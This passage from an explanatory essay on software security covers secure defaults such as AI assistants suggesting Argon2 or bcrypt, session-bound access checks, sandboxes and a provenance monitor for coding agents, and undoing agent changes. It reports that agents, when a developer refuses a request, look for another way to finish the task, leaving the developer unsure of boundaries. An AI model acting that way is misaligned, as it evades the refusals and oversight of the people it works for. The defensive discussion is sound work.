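The main objection is that the researchers told people to use Let's Hash. At work, developers would have to know about the site and choose it, and many now ask an AI assistant instead, so the assistant's usual answer becomes the default. If the assistant produces Argon2 or bcrypt whenever someone asks for a registration page, it does the same job as Let's Hash, and developers don't have to find the site. Gemini may already have had some of this effect in Jost and colleagues' experiment, where insecure password storage was about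 half as common with Gemini as without it.

Defaults can help with access control, too. The shop's developers could build all their profile pages on a shared component that takes the customer's ID from the login session and ignores any ID in the request. Customer 4117 could then no longer reach another customer's profile by changing the number. If support staff need to edit other people's profiles, someone would have to write an exception, which could contain a mistake. But the exception would appear in the diff as added lines, which a reviewer is more likely to notice than a missing check.

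Defaults work only for problems that their designers foresaw, and they become outdated. A component that used MD5 in 1995, for example, would have spread a weakness to every program built on it. Somebody therefore has to maintain the defaults, but one expert can do that for hundreds of developers.

### Agents that can do less damage

Tool makers can apply the same idea to agents by limiting what happens when a developer approves the wrong action. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, more than half the answers about what would justify giving agents more autonomy were requests for bounded, visible or reversible actions. A *sandbox* bounds an agent's actions by running it in an isolated environment where it can reach only certain files and network addresses. The agent can run tests there without asking for approval, and the developer sees a request only when the agent needs something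 outside the sandbox.

Hossain and colleagues tested a related safeguard, a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and checks each proposed action against the user's restrictions. It recognised 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions, including those it lacked enough evidence to judge, one agent did something forbidden in 5.0% of test runs, down from 43.3%, but completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. People shown the best approval request still approved 24.2% of unsafe actions. The two results come from different tests, but they suggest that blocking clear violations automatically is better than asking a person about each one.

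These limits work only if someone sets them correctly. A sandbox that includes the shop's customer database doesn't protect the database. The monitor can't enforce a restriction that the user never stated, and developers may get frustrated with strict limits and switch them off. Refusing a single request often doesn't stop an agent, because it looks for another way to finish the task. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue another way, and could no longer tell whether it was staying within the boundary.

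Being able to undo an agent's work helps most with changes to files. If the agent works on a copy of the project, the developer can throw the copy away and check a log to see what else the agent did. But nobody can undo a leak like the shop's, so it makes sense to deny an agent passwords and unrestricted internet access from the start, and to give it more freedom with files that the team can restore.
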